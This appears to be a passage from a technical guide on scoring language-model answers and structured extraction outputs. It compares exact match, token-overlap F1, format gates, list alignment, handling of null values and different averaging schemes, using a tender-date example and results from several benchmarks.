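BiDAF, XLNet and Luke all copied their answers from the source text. A language model writes its own, so it has more ways to phrase a correct answer and more ways to add something false. Bulian and colleagues warn that their classifier tends to accept a more specific answer, such as one with a middle name or a more precise date, even if the source doesn't support it. For the tender, it might accept "14 March 2026" where the text and the reference give only "March 2026".

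Later studies had people judge generated answers directly. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) found that string comparison severely underestimated the models' accuracy, and that most exact-match failures came from variations in the form of the answer. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared five systems on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, human judges scored the systems 5 to 20 points higher than string matching did. One system ranked last by string matching, at 50.7%, but third by human judgment, at 70.3%. On TriviaQA, the difference was at most 5 points, and both methods ranked the systems in the same order. One likely reason is that TriviaQA lists many accepted aliases for each answer.

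People also need to agree on what counts as a right answer. In *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025), pairs of native speakers judged generated answers to questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine on four criteria: whether the answer was correct, whether everything in it was true, whether it kept to the question, and whether it was grammatical and in the right language. An answer could count as correct despite minor invented details. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, averaged 0.84 for correctness but 0.70 for keeping to the question. Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.7% of the Czech text questions correctly, but only 53.4% of its answers met all four criteria.

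Libovický and colleagues then compared these judgments with several automatic scores. The two closest to token-overlap F1 were chrF, which counts shared character sequences, and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words in common. For the text questions, both ranked whole systems much as people did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.83. For single answers, the correlations fell to 0.59 and 0.48, compared with 0.79 for a language model acting as judge. Libovický and colleagues think the overlap scores did well on whole systems because many answers are names, which leave little room for rewording.

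### Why lenient matching sometimes changes little

Schroeder, Jaldi and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in a task closer to extraction. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education*, they had three models extract 24 variables from each of 112 studies and compared the results with a person's. They first counted only exact matches, then also accepted answers that were accurate but not identical.

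| Model | Exact match | Lenient match | Gain in points | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.1% | 75.8% | 3.6 | 13% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71.1% | 73.3% | 2.2 | 8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 62.3% | 66.4% | 4.2 | 11% |

Lenient matching thus accepted about a tenth of the failures, while Bulian and colleagues' raters accepted between 41% and 71%. The main reason seems to be that these models, all from 2024, were often wrong. For the nine variables that the studies state explicitly, such as duration, 15.2% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers gave data that didn't match the person's. Lenient matching reduced this only to 14.1%. In another 3.2% of cases, the model wrongly marked the information as not reported, which allowing for different wording can't correct.

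The gain from lenient matching also depends on the type of answer. It was between 1.1 and 2.6 points on the explicit variables, where around a fifth of all answers were a correct "not reported", which leaves no room for rewording. It was between 2.9 and 5.1 points on the other 15 variables, where the models had to assign each study to a category.

Bulian and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Raters accepted 41% of the failures of BiDAF, the weakest of their three systems, but about 70% of the other two systems' failures. A better system makes fewer real errors, so differences in wording account for a larger share of its failures. If the same holds for extraction, models newer than the ones Schroeder and colleagues used should have a larger share of right answers among their failures.

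Missing output widened the difference for one model, Mistral Large 2, which returned nothing for nine of the 112 studies. Schroeder and colleagues counted all the variables of these studies as mismatches. Those mismatches made up about 8% of all the values and roughly a fifth of the model's exact-match failures, and lenient matching could not recover any of them.

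## Scoring whole records

Each of the five tender outputs held a single value, so each received a single score. Most extraction tasks return records with many fields, and one record can have the right buyer and the wrong closing date. A script scores such a record in five steps:

1. It flattens the record into a list of paths, each with one value.
2. It pairs the values in the output with those in the reference.
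3. It scores each pair, for example with exact match or token-overlap F1.
4. It assigns a score to outputs that failed the format check.
5. It averages over fields and records.

Evaluators pair values, handle failed outputs and average scores in different ways, and these choices can affect a result more than switching models does.

### Flattening a record

Flattening removes the nesting from a record. The fuller tender record used to illustrate format accuracy has one object inside another:

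```
{"buyer": "City of Leeds",
 "contract_value": 250000,
 "closing_date": "14 March 2026",
 "contact": {"email": "tenders@example.org"}}
```

After flattening, it is a list of four paths and their values:

```
buyer            "City of Leeds"
contract_value   250000
closing_date     "14 March 2026"
contact.email    "tenders@example.org"
```

*AgenticIE* (2025), which covers regulatory documents, flattens fields such as "Declared Performance", whose value is an object with entries like a fire class. The script can then treat each nested value like any other. Without flattening, it would have to compare the whole object as one string, and one wrong entry would make all the others count as wrong.

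Singh and colleagues compute three content scores from the paths. G is the set of paths in the reference:

- Value accuracy = (paths in G where the output has exactly the reference value) / |G|
- Token F1 = (sum of the token-overlap F1 scores of all paths in G) / |G|, where a path missing from the output scores 0
- All fields correct = 1 if the output equals the reference after sorting the field names in both, otherwise 0

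They call the token F1 "faithfulness", although it compares the output with the reference, not the source text. They call the last score "perfect response".

Their worked example is a record about the film director Hal Ashby:

| Path | Reference | Output | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name | Hal Ashby | Hal Ashby | 1 | 1 |
| nationality | American | United States | 0 | 0 |
| is_alive | false | false | 1 | 1 |
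| Average | | | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The all-fields-correct score is 0. The output fits the schema and has all the expected paths, so every structural score is 1.

If the model had written "American film director" as the nationality, value accuracy would still be 0.667. Singh and colleagues write that such an answer would score high on token F1, but their formula gives it 2 × 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.5. The average token F1 for the record would be 0.833.

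Value accuracy and token F1 both divide by the number of reference paths, so neither penalizes extra fields. An output with the right name, nationality and is_alive value plus ten invented fields would have a value accuracy of 1, and only its all-fields-correct score would fall to 0.

### Lists

Because paths include list positions, a script that pairs equal paths compares the first item with the first item, the second with the second and so on. Suppose the reference lists three lots in the order roads, bridges, lighting:

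| Lots in the output | Right by position | Right after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| roads, bridges, lighting | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| lighting, roads, bridges | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| bridges, lighting | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In the last row, the model left out the first lot, which shifted the other two out of position. Singh and colleagues compare by position deliberately, because the order of receipt lines or speaker turns is part of the information. They also list positional comparison as a limitation, since the order doesn't matter in many lists. Their all-fields-correct score has the same problem because it sorts field names but not list items.

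For unordered lists, the script first has to match output items to reference items. This is easy for single words but harder for objects with several fields, any of which may be wrong. One approach is to choose key fields that identify an item. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) matches laboratory measurements by five fields, including the compound and the cell line, and scores only the remaining fields, such as the measured concentration. It also reports results with a three-field key, which turns the assay type and the cell line into scored fields. The field scores cover only matched records, so a system could find one measurement in ten and still have perfect field scores. Record-level scores are needed to account for the missed measurements.

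Another approach compares every output item with every reference item and pairs the most similar ones. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, a case study on growing two crops in one field, uses a greedy version of this. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) sorts all possible pairs by similarity, accepts the best one, then the best one among the items still unpaired, and so on. A greedy choice can spoil a later one. In this invented example, the numbers show how many of five fields agree between two reference lots and two extracted lots:

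| | Extracted lot 1 | Extracted lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference lot X | 4 | 3 |
| Reference lot Y | 3 | 0 |

The greedy method pairs X with 1, which leaves Y with 2, and 4 of the 10 fields agree. Pairing X with 2 and Y with 1 makes 6 agree. The Hungarian algorithm would find this second pairing. *ExtractBench: A Benchmark for Schema-Guided Enterprise Document Extraction* (2026), a different benchmark from the ExtractBench by Ferguson and colleagues, uses a method of this kind. Each output item can pair only once, so a duplicate lowers precision.

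The greedy method in the crop study requires no minimum similarity between paired records, so it will pair a record the model invented with an annotated record the model missed even if they have nothing in common. The script then counts wrong values instead of one invented record and one missed record.

*LitXBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting experiments from scientific papers, aligns lists of materials and measurements with the Hungarian algorithm. The order of processing steps matters, so the benchmark compares those lists with an edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other.

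Ferguson and colleagues use a language model for the alignment. It receives both lists and the scoring rules for each field, and returns the matched pairs, the missed items and the spurious ones. It can pair "ABC Corp" with "ABC Corporation" without the special rule a string comparison would need, but it can also make mistakes.

The simplest alternative to alignment is to check whether each reference value occurs anywhere in the output. *TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on understanding tables, reports this as relaxed accuracy, alongside a field accuracy that compares values by position. Relaxed accuracy accepts a correct value in the wrong place, so if a model swapped the opening and closing dates of a tender, both would count as correct.

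### Missing, null and invented values

A JSON record can be silent about a field in two ways. It can leave the field out, or include it with the value null. Ferguson and colleagues keep these states apart from each other and from a field with a value, which makes several kinds of error visible:

| Reference | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2026 | 14 March 2026 | correct |
| 14 March 2026 | 14 May 2026 | wrong value |
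| 14 March 2026 | null, or no such field | omission |
| null | 14 March 2026 | invention |
| null | null | correct blank |
| null | no such field | depends on the script |

Omitted and invented values can cause different problems. Somebody may notice a missing closing date and fill it in, but an invented one looks like any other date in the database.

The last row of the table matters because models and annotators mark missing values in different ways. Under the formula for value accuracy, an output that omits the field scores 0 because it has no path to compare, even though the reference also records no value. The prompts in *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads documents from images, specify an empty string for a missing value. Schubert and Bießmann wrote "N/A" in their reference tables, then filled the blank grade and credit cells in the models' output with "N/A". A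 script that treats null, an empty string, "N/A" and an absent field as equivalent avoids penalising a model for its notation.

The schema also influences how a model reports absence. The schema in the tender example requires closing_date to be a string, so null would fail validation. For a notice without a date, the model can only return an empty string, a word such as "unknown" or an invented date. The schema can allow both types instead:

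```
"closing_date": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
```

Evaluators also disagree about whether a field correctly left blank should earn credit. *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025), which evaluates tables that models build from text, gives a score of 1 to a cell that is empty in both the reference and the output. The protein study leaves such fields out of precision, recall and F1, on the grounds that they are weak evidence of how well a model extracts information.

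Correct blanks can inflate a score, as they did with the German statute references. If the reference leaves six of a record's ten fields blank, a model that returns ten nulls scores 60% when matching blanks count as correct and 0% when they don't. Reporting scores for blank and filled fields separately avoids this problem.

### Outputs that fail the format check

An output that fails the format check may have no values to score, and evaluators handle this in two ways. Gating sets the content scores of a failed output to 0 and keeps it in the average. A valid-only score leaves it out. Ahsan and colleagues give both formulas for a task in which models rebuild a table from an image as HTML, Markdown or LaTeX code. Let u be 1 for a usable output and 0 for any other, and let s be its content score:

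Valid-only score = (u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + u_N s_N) / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)

Gated score = (u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + u_N s_N) / N

The gated score therefore equals the valid-only score multiplied by the share of usable outputs.

In the tender example, only A, B and C pass the format check with a strict parser. Their exact match scores are 1, 0 and 0 and their F1 scores 1, 0.667 and 0, which gives:

| Score | Gated (all five outputs) | Valid-only (A, B and C) |
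|---|---|---|
| Format accuracy | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Token-overlap F1 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Exact match | 0.20 | 0.33 |

A valid-only score can rise when a model gets worse. If the model had also answered B and C in plain sentences, only A would remain valid, and valid-only exact match would rise from 0.33 to 1.00, while gated exact match would stay at 0.20.

The order of the gated column is no accident. For a failed output, all three scores are 0. For an output that passes, exact match is at most F1 (with the rule for empty strings described earlier), F1 is at most 1, and the format score is exactly 1. Since the inequality holds for every output, it holds for the averages:

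gated exact match ≤ gated F1 ≤ format accuracy

A results table that breaks this order must have applied different rules to the two scores. In *PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, models had to answer smart-home commands with device operations inside curly brackets. Execution accuracy requires all the intended operations but accepts an answer without the brackets, whereas F1 over the operations doesn't. With the most explicit commands and access to earlier dialogues, DeepSeek-V3 reached 94.1% execution accuracy but an F1 of 81.7 in households with several users. Extra operations also contributed to the gap, because they lower F1 without changing execution accuracy.

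### How strict the gate is

A gate can check more than whether the output parses. Singh and colleagues set the content scores to 0 for any schema violation. In the fuller tender record, writing the contract value as the string "250000" would reduce value accuracy to 0, even if the buyer, closing date and email address are all correct.

For their text records, they add a second gate. It sets value accuracy and token F1 to 0 unless the F1 score over the paths is at least 0.95. Suppose a model returns all four fields of the tender record correctly and adds a fifth, and the schema allows extra fields. The output has 5 paths, the reference has 4, and they share 4:

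Path F1 = 2 × 4 / (5 + 4) = 0.89

This is below 0.95, so the record scores 0 for content despite its four correct values. A record with one extra path needs at least ten reference paths to reach 0.95 (20/21, or 0.952). The median text schema in the benchmark has four fields. One extra field can therefore reduce a small record's content score to 0 without affecting a large record's score.

For records from images and meeting transcripts, the benchmark uses a softer gate. It multiplies the scores by (path F1 / 0.90)², capped at 1. The tender record with the extra field would keep 97.5% of its score. Singh and colleagues didn't test how sensitive their results are to these thresholds.

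Evaluators also have to decide which documents to include in the average. The 2026 benchmark that shares the name ExtractBench gives 0 for any document that a system rejects or fails to return, so that every system is averaged over the same documents. The crop study treats a missing output as an empty set of records, but only for papers where at least one of the compared approaches produced output, so a paper where all of them failed doesn't lower any approach's score.

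### Averaging over fields, records and schemas

A micro-average pools the fields from all records and computes one score. A macro-average computes a score for each record, or each type of document, and averages those scores. Suppose a system gets all 4 fields of one tender right and 20 of the 40 fields of another. The micro-average is 24/44, or 55%, and the macro-average is (100% + 50%) / 2, or 75%. Records with more fields count for more in the micro-average, while a macro-average over records weights them all equally.

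The results of Ferguson and colleagues show how far apart these averages can be. Their documents use five schemas, and they counted every field of an invalid output as failed:

| Schema | Valid outputs | All fields | Fields in valid outputs | Fields passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 40 of 60 | 780 | 520 | 439 | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 14 of 36 | 576 | 224 | 120 | 20.8% |
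| Résumés | 26 of 42 | 1,302 | 806 | 240 | 18.4% |
| Sports results | 27 of 30 | 360 | 324 | 45 | 12.5% |
| Company filings | 0 of 42 | 15,498 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 107 of 210 | 18,516 | 1,874 | 844 | 4.6% |

Several pass rates for the same outputs are defensible:

- 4.6% of all fields passed, which is the micro-average (844 of 18,516).
- 28.0% passed without the company filings (844 of 3,018).
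- 21.6% is the plain average of the five schemas, a macro-average.
- 72.9% is the published pass rate within valid outputs.

The filings make up 84% of all fields, so they pull the micro-average down to 4.6%, but they have only a fifth of the weight in the average over schemas.

The formula for gated scores works only if both factors count the same thing. The pass rates count fields, so the other factor must be the share of fields in valid outputs. That share is only 10.1% (1,874 of 18,516), because the outputs for the largest records were all invalid. Of those 1,874 fields, 844 passed, or 45.0%, so the overall pass rate is 10.1% × 45.0%, or 4.6%. Multiplying the share of outputs that were valid, about 51%, by the 72.9% pass rate would wrongly give 37%.

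That 45.0% doesn't match the published 72.9%. If 844 fields passed, 72.9% implies about 1,158 fields in total, so the published calculation seems to have left out some 700 fields that the other pass rates include. Ferguson and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They warn that the valid-only rate comes from a biased sample, since the outputs that succeed tend to come from easier documents. GPT-5 had the highest valid-only pass rate, 80.4%, against 74.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. But only 13 of GPT-5's outputs were valid, and ten of these were credit agreements, the easiest documents. Over all fields, Gemini 3 Flash was ahead, with 6.9% against 4.0%. On the ten credit agreements, where both models always returned valid records, GPT-5 led by only 1.5 points. Comparing models only on documents where all of them returned valid records removes this bias, but it doesn't measure how they perform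 on harder documents.

What counts as a field also varies. The 35 reference records contain 12,867 values, counting every entry in every list, but only 3,086 schema fields. An average research paper has about 310 list items and a schema of 16 fields, so a few errors can determine whether a long list passes. Sports results had the highest share of valid outputs but a pass rate of 12.5%, partly because mismatches in the nested athlete records caused whole lists to fail even though their values were mostly right.

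An average over sources also depends on how they are weighted. In their overall ranking, Singh and colleagues weight each record by the complexity of its schema (3 for hard, 2 for medium). Text records get 93% of the total weight because there are 5,000 of them and only 324 from images and meetings. Weighting the three sources equally would move Gemma 4 31B from tenth place to first on value accuracy.

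### How many records are entirely right

An average over fields doesn't show how many records a program could use without corrections. If each field is right with probability p, independently of the others, a record with n fields is entirely right with probability pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per field:

| Fields per record | Records with every field right |
|---|---|
| 4 | 81% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
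| 100 | 0.6% |

For 95% of 20-field records to be perfect, accuracy per field would have to be 99.7%. For the company filings with 369 fields, even 99.9% accuracy per field would leave nearly a third of the records with at least one error.

Errors are rarely independent, so the true figure can be much higher or lower than an estimate that assumes they are. In 20-field records with 95% accuracy per field, all the errors might fall in the same 5% of the records, perhaps illegible scans, which leaves 95% of the records perfect. If the model always got the same field wrong and everything else right, accuracy per field would also be 95%, but no record would be perfect. The all-fields-correct rate therefore has to be counted from the records, not calculated from the average. Listing accuracy by field would reveal the second case, and a clearer description of that field might fix it.

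### Composite scores

Some evaluations combine format and content into one number for ranking models. Tenckhoff and colleagues use an equal mix of two parts:

Score = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × DOC

DOC = (share of completely correct records) × (1 − share of failed outputs)

The F1 part combines a score for field names, weighted 0.25, with a score for values, weighted 0.75. A missing field lowers both scores, which is one reason for the low weight on names.

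Gemma 3 1B and Phi 3.5 tied at 0.49 in the ranking by Tenckhoff and colleagues. Gemma had an F1 of 0.89 and a DOC of 0.10, while Phi 3.5 had 0.95 and 0.03. The Phi 3 family failed unusually often to return a usable object with this prompt, so the high F1 suggests that F1 was calculated without the failed outputs, like a valid-only score. The tie depends on the weights. Tenckhoff and colleagues tried weights for DOC between 0.3 and 0.7 before settling on 0.5. At 0.3, Phi 3.5 leads by 0.674 to 0.653, and at 0.7, Gemma leads by 0.337 to 0.306.

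The rules for partial credit can also hide wrong values. The F1 part gives full credit to a text value that differs from the reference in at most a tenth of its characters. This suits typing errors in names, but dates in this benchmark are ten characters long, so 14.05.2026 counts as correct when the reference is 14.03.2026. The DOC part does register the error, because the record is no longer completely correct.

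Singh and colleagues compute their overall score as the unweighted average of seven scores. Four of these measure structure: pass rate, path recall, structure coverage and type safety. A model that returned the right fields with the right types but filled them all with wrong values sharing no words with the reference would score 1 on these four and 0 on the other three, for an overall score of 0.57. In their ranking, GPT-5.4 came first although two other models got more values right.

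A weighted score can be ambiguous even when the weights reflect clear priorities. *LitXBench* gives measurements a weight of 0.50, process conditions 0.20, and materials and microstructures 0.15 each. A system that extracts every measurement and nothing else therefore gets the same score, 0.50, as one that extracts everything except the measurements.

*When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) combines format and content without weights. Its output accuracy gives 1 to an answer that is both right and in valid JSON with the required fields, and 0 to any other. The script checks each output for both, and multiplying average correctness by average validity could give a different result. If half of the answers are right and half are valid, the product is 25%, but the share that are both could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

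Without any instructions about format, three small models solved 77% to 85% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but their output accuracy was 0% because none returned JSON. When a short prompt asked for JSON, Gemma 2 9B solved 88.4% of the problems. Its output accuracy was still 0% because it wrapped every object in Markdown code-block marks, which the strict parser rejected. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also wrapped its JSON in these marks and had an output accuracy of 0%, although 95.7% of its answers were right.

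A score of 0% is accurate for a pipeline with that parser, but the combined score alone doesn't show whether the model got the format wrong or didn't know the answers. Here, a line of code that strips the marks would have recovered nearly all of Gemma's right answers. Reporting task accuracy and the share of valid outputs next to the combined score, as Galeone and colleagues do, shows the cause.

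## How and how often the three scores disagree

You can't tell from a combined score which check an output failed, so the table lists the scores separately for the five tender outputs. The scores are for a strict parser and the schema that accepts any string, and outputs that fail to parse get a content score of 0.

| Output | Format check | Exact match | Token-overlap F1 | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
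| A: `{"closing_date": "14 March 2026"}` | pass | 1 | 1 | accept |
| B: `{"closing_date": "14 May 2026"}` | pass | 0 | 0.667 | reject |
| C: `{"closing_date": "2026-03-14"}` | pass | 0 | 0 | accept |
| D: `The closing date is 14 March 2026.` | fail | 0 | 0 | accept |
| E: `{"closing_date": "14 March 2026",}` | fail | 0 | 0 | accept |
| Average | 60% | 20% | 0.333 | 80% |

Only A does well in every column. The format check matches the person's judgment on only two outputs, A and C, even though its 60% looks close to the person's 80%. It passes B, which has the wrong month, and fails D and E, which have the right date. Exact match also matches the person's judgment on two outputs, A and B.

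The averages of two scores don't show how often the scores agree, because that depends on which outputs pass each one. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, studied this problem in fact-checking, where a claim counts only if the model's verdict is right and the evidence submitted with it is complete. They measured how many more claims counted when a better search method supplied the evidence. For the open model Qwen3-8B on one dataset, the increase in this gain expected from the average rates was 0.11 points when the input was made longer. The actual increase was 1.17 points, mainly because the longer input led the model to give the right verdict on many more of the claims whose evidence had improved.

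### Four causes and their cures

The four outputs cause disagreements for different reasons. Common remedies are to collect more references, loosen the normalisation or improve the parser.

| Output | Cause | More references | Looser normalisation | Better parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | wrong answer with shared words | no | no | no |
| C | right answer in another notation | yes, by adding "2026-03-14" | yes, by converting dates to one notation | no |
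| D | right answer in the wrong form | no | no | yes, if it can find a date in a sentence |
| E | right answer that fails only a strict parser | no | no | yes, if it deletes the comma |

If an evaluator applies all the remedies that work, format accuracy rises to 100%, exact match to 80% and F1 to 0.933. Exact match then agrees with the person on every output, while the other two scores are too high because of B.

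None of the remedies can lower B's score, because its format was already valid, extra references can only raise F1, and looser normalisation can only make more strings equal. They all accept more answers, so they help only when a score is too strict. To correct B's score, the evaluator has to stop giving partial credit in date fields. Exact match can also become too generous if normalisation goes too far, as when "10.50" matches "1050".

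### The Structured Output Benchmark

The Structured Output Benchmark, which Singh and colleagues published in April 2026, scores the same outputs in several ways and so shows how often such cases arise in practice. Each record pairs a question about a text with a schema and a reference answer. The 5,324 records come from three sources:

- 5,000 text records, built from questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia passages
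- 209 image records, built from PDF pages such as tables and old scans
- 115 audio records, built from meetings

All the models received text, including transcripts of the pages and meetings, so the benchmark doesn't test vision or speech recognition. The meeting transcripts are by far the longest inputs, at 7,373 tokens on average against 919 for the text records. Singh and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning where the provider allowed it. Their firm makes one of the 21 models, Interfaze-Beta, which came fifth on text by value accuracy, the share of reference values that a model reproduced exactly.

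The table shows six of the models on the text records, with their ranks among all 21 in brackets.

| Model | Schema pass rate | Token F1 | Value accuracy | Perfect records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.972 (16) | 0.884 (2) | 0.830 (1) | 0.526 (1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.999 (1) | 0.887 (1) | 0.825 (3) | 0.486 (6) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.951 (18) | 0.851 (14) | 0.800 (10) | 0.501 (4) |
| GPT-5 | 0.988 (4) | 0.878 (4) | 0.795 (13) | 0.412 (16) |
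| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.991 (2) | 0.835 (17) | 0.774 (16) | 0.416 (14) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.858 (21) | 0.752 (21) | 0.693 (21) | 0.376 (21) |

GPT-5.4 passed the schema check on 99.9% of records, but only 48.6% of its records were perfect. Part of this gap may come from fields that no model could be expected to match. In the paper's example, which asks whether two film directors have the same nationality, the schema requires a "reasoning" text field along with the names and nationalities. To get a perfect record, a model would have to word its explanation exactly like the reference.

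GPT-5 ranked 4th on token F1 but 13th on value accuracy. The average F1 of values that fail exact match is (F1 − EM) / (1 − EM). For GPT-5 this was 0.40, the highest of all 21 models, against 0.27 for Nemotron. GPT-5 missed the exact string more often than the leaders did, but its misses shared more words with the annotations, which explains the difference in rank. These misses could be harmless rewordings or errors like B, and the averages don't show which.

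Ranks also exaggerate small differences. The top nine models on token F1 are within 0.017 of each other. On schema pass rate, Nemotron ranks 2nd but scores at most 0.017 higher than the model ranked 15th.

On the image and audio records, the pass rate and the content scores were further apart. Nemotron passed the schema check on 99.1% of the meeting records but got only 15.2% of the values exactly right. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best value accuracy on meetings, at 23.7%, and a token F1 of 0.464. Exact match is harsh here because a reference such as "Write baseline for prototype" sums up a conversation and can be worded in many ways. Models also lose points if they list tasks in a different order from the reference.

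The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones will probably score higher. Interfaze's leaderboard page, *structured output benchmark*, states that every frontier model has a pass rate above 95%. This fits the text records, but on images GPT-5.4 reached 92.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 78.6%. The pass rate also depends on how it is defined. Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* describes it as the share of responses that are parseable JSON, whereas the formula in the paper also requires them to fit the schema.

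### Real errors and changes of notation

Singh and colleagues list seven values that passed the schema check but failed exact match, and sort them into real errors and changes of notation or wording. The last column adds each value's token-overlap F1 after SQuAD normalisation.

| Reference | Model's value | Singh and colleagues' verdict | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| country music artist | American country music artist | error | 0.857 |
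| ISITEK Project | ISITEK | error | 0.667 |
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | error | 0.571 |
| around 30 minutes | A bit more than real time | error | 0 |
| ISBN: 978-1-118-90210-3 | 978-1-118-90210-3 | notation | 0.667 |
| December 1st | First of December | notation | 0.400 |
| 1 (extremely true) to 7 (not true at all) | Scale of one to seven | notation, with some loss | 0.143 |

No F1 threshold separates the two groups. A threshold low enough to accept "First of December" also accepts three of the four errors, including the wrong age range. The remedies from the tender example would work for the date and for the ISBN, where a rule can remove the label. They would not help with the age range, which is the same kind of error as B.

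Some of the verdicts are debatable. "American" does not appear in the source, so it is an error if the task is to report only what the text supports, but someone who only wanted to know the artist's occupation might accept the answer. The examples are a selection, and the paper doesn't report how many of the failed values belong to each group.

### 171,228 answers scored by a model judge

A much larger comparison comes from research on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents for a language model to answer from. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four small open models questions about invented events, so the models could not answer from memory. The models received up to five documents and were told to give the shortest correct answer. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared each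 answer with the reference and marked it correct or incorrect.

Across 171,228 answers, the judge never marked an exact match as incorrect. Answers that it accepted without a verbatim match made up 32.0% of the total. The judge accepted at most 87.8% of answers in any setting, so exact match missed more than a third of the answers that the judge accepted.

The scores also disagreed about the main result. When the documents came from different kinds of sources, such as news and blogs, going from one document to five raised the judged correctness of Llama 3.1 8B from 72.6% to 87.8%. But exact match and F1 fell in every setting as the number of documents grew, so going by those two scores, the extra documents would have seemed to make the answers worse.

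Ross and colleagues attribute the fall to answers growing longer as the models received more documents. Exact match dropped most for the models whose answers lengthened most. Token recall, the share of reference tokens found in the answer, held steady or rose, because extra words don't lower it. Extra words lower F1 most when the reference is short, and the median reference was only two tokens long.

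These figures depend on the judge's lenient instructions, which were to accept an answer that includes the reference along with other information, or that names it in a short list, and to accept in case of doubt. Under these rules, "14 March or 14 May 2026" would count as correct for the tender, although a bidder couldn't act on it. An exact match is also almost certain to pass. Because the instructions resemble token recall, the close agreement between recall and the judge is weaker evidence than it seems. Ross and colleagues report no check of the judge against people, and the 32.0% includes some answers that a stricter person would reject.

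### Exact match above the judge

Exact match can also be the more generous score. *Cognition on Graph* (2026) describes a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia and a large database of facts, and scores it and 11 other methods in three ways. These are the results for the three methods with the highest exact match on WebQSP, a set of fairly simple questions, with ranks among the 12 in brackets:

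| Method | Exact match | Model judge | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoG | 82.4% (1) | 63.3% (9) | 56.0 (5) |
| ToG-2 | 81.9% (2) | 70.2% (3) | 60.6 (1) |
| Cognition on Graph | 81.8% (3) | 76.6% (1) | 50.4 (8) |

All three exact-match scores are higher than the judge's. The paper's exact match can match the reference anywhere in the response, so it is closer to a containment test and can credit an answer that mentions the right name in passing. The judge could rate an answer partly correct, which counted as a failure.

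The paper does not explain why its own system has a low F1. The system may have listed several correct answers to questions that have more than one. The script compares the whole list with each reference and keeps the best score, so a list of four correct one-word names would get an F1 of only 0.4.

The team also checked samples by hand. For 9.1% of ToG-2's exact matches and 1.8% of their own system's, the model had not reached the right answer, and the script had found the matching string in its reasoning. The failures of their own system break down as follows:

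| Cause | Share of sampled failures |
|---|---|
| right answer rejected by the string comparison | 37.8% |
| faulty question or reference | 26.7% |
| reference out of date | 6.7% |
| error by the system | 28.9% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 45 failures, and the team judged its own system, so the share of real errors could be higher. The 37.8% is slightly below the range for Bulian and colleagues' three systems, where raters accepted 41% to 71% of failures.

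### Ability or answer style

A model can rank higher because it gets more values right or because its answers suit the scoring script. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*More Than Just Style*, 2026) trained two variants of each of several small models, one to prefer logic and one to prefer empathy. The two variants of Llama 3.2 3B scored 78.5% and 78.4% on school mathematics problems when the script accepted any number that matched the reference, but 35.0% and 13.1% in an evaluation that took only the last number. Other settings may have differed between the two evaluations, but a 22-point gap that nearly disappears under another extraction rule is poor evidence of a difference in mathematical ability.

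In a second test by Liu and colleagues, the models still differed in accuracy under a better parser. The models had to give a single label for whether a speaker was committed to a statement. Each version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 1,009 outputs. The output was only a label in 819 cases for the logic variant, 580 for the original model and 77 for the empathy variant, which usually added an explanation. With a parser that read the first label and ignored the rest, extra text no longer lowered the score, but accuracy was still 55.5% for the logic variant, 33.2% for the original model and 16.8% for the empathy variant. The empathy variant had answered "uncertain" 96% of the time, so its low score reflects its judgments as well as its format.

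The same question arises for the image records in the Structured Output Benchmark. Gemma 4 31B ranked first there on value accuracy, but failed records count as 0. Dividing value accuracy by the pass rate gives the accuracy within the records that passed:

| Model | Schema pass rate | Value accuracy | Value accuracy in passing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.995 | 0.672 | 0.675 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.849 | 0.575 | 0.677 |
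| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.786 | 0.559 | 0.711 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.764 | 0.525 | 0.687 |

Gemma leads by almost ten points because of its pass rate. The last column may overstate the other three models' scores, since their passing records could be the easier ones, but it isn't evidence that Gemma reads the documents better. The lead still matters if the program using the records rejects invalid ones.

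The requested answer format also matters. In Chen and Li's tests on one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one invalid response in 13.97% of cases when asked for a letter code and in 8.16% when asked to write out the label. Their main estimates for that dataset changed little with a more tolerant parser, which suggests that format errors did not cause the effect they were studying.

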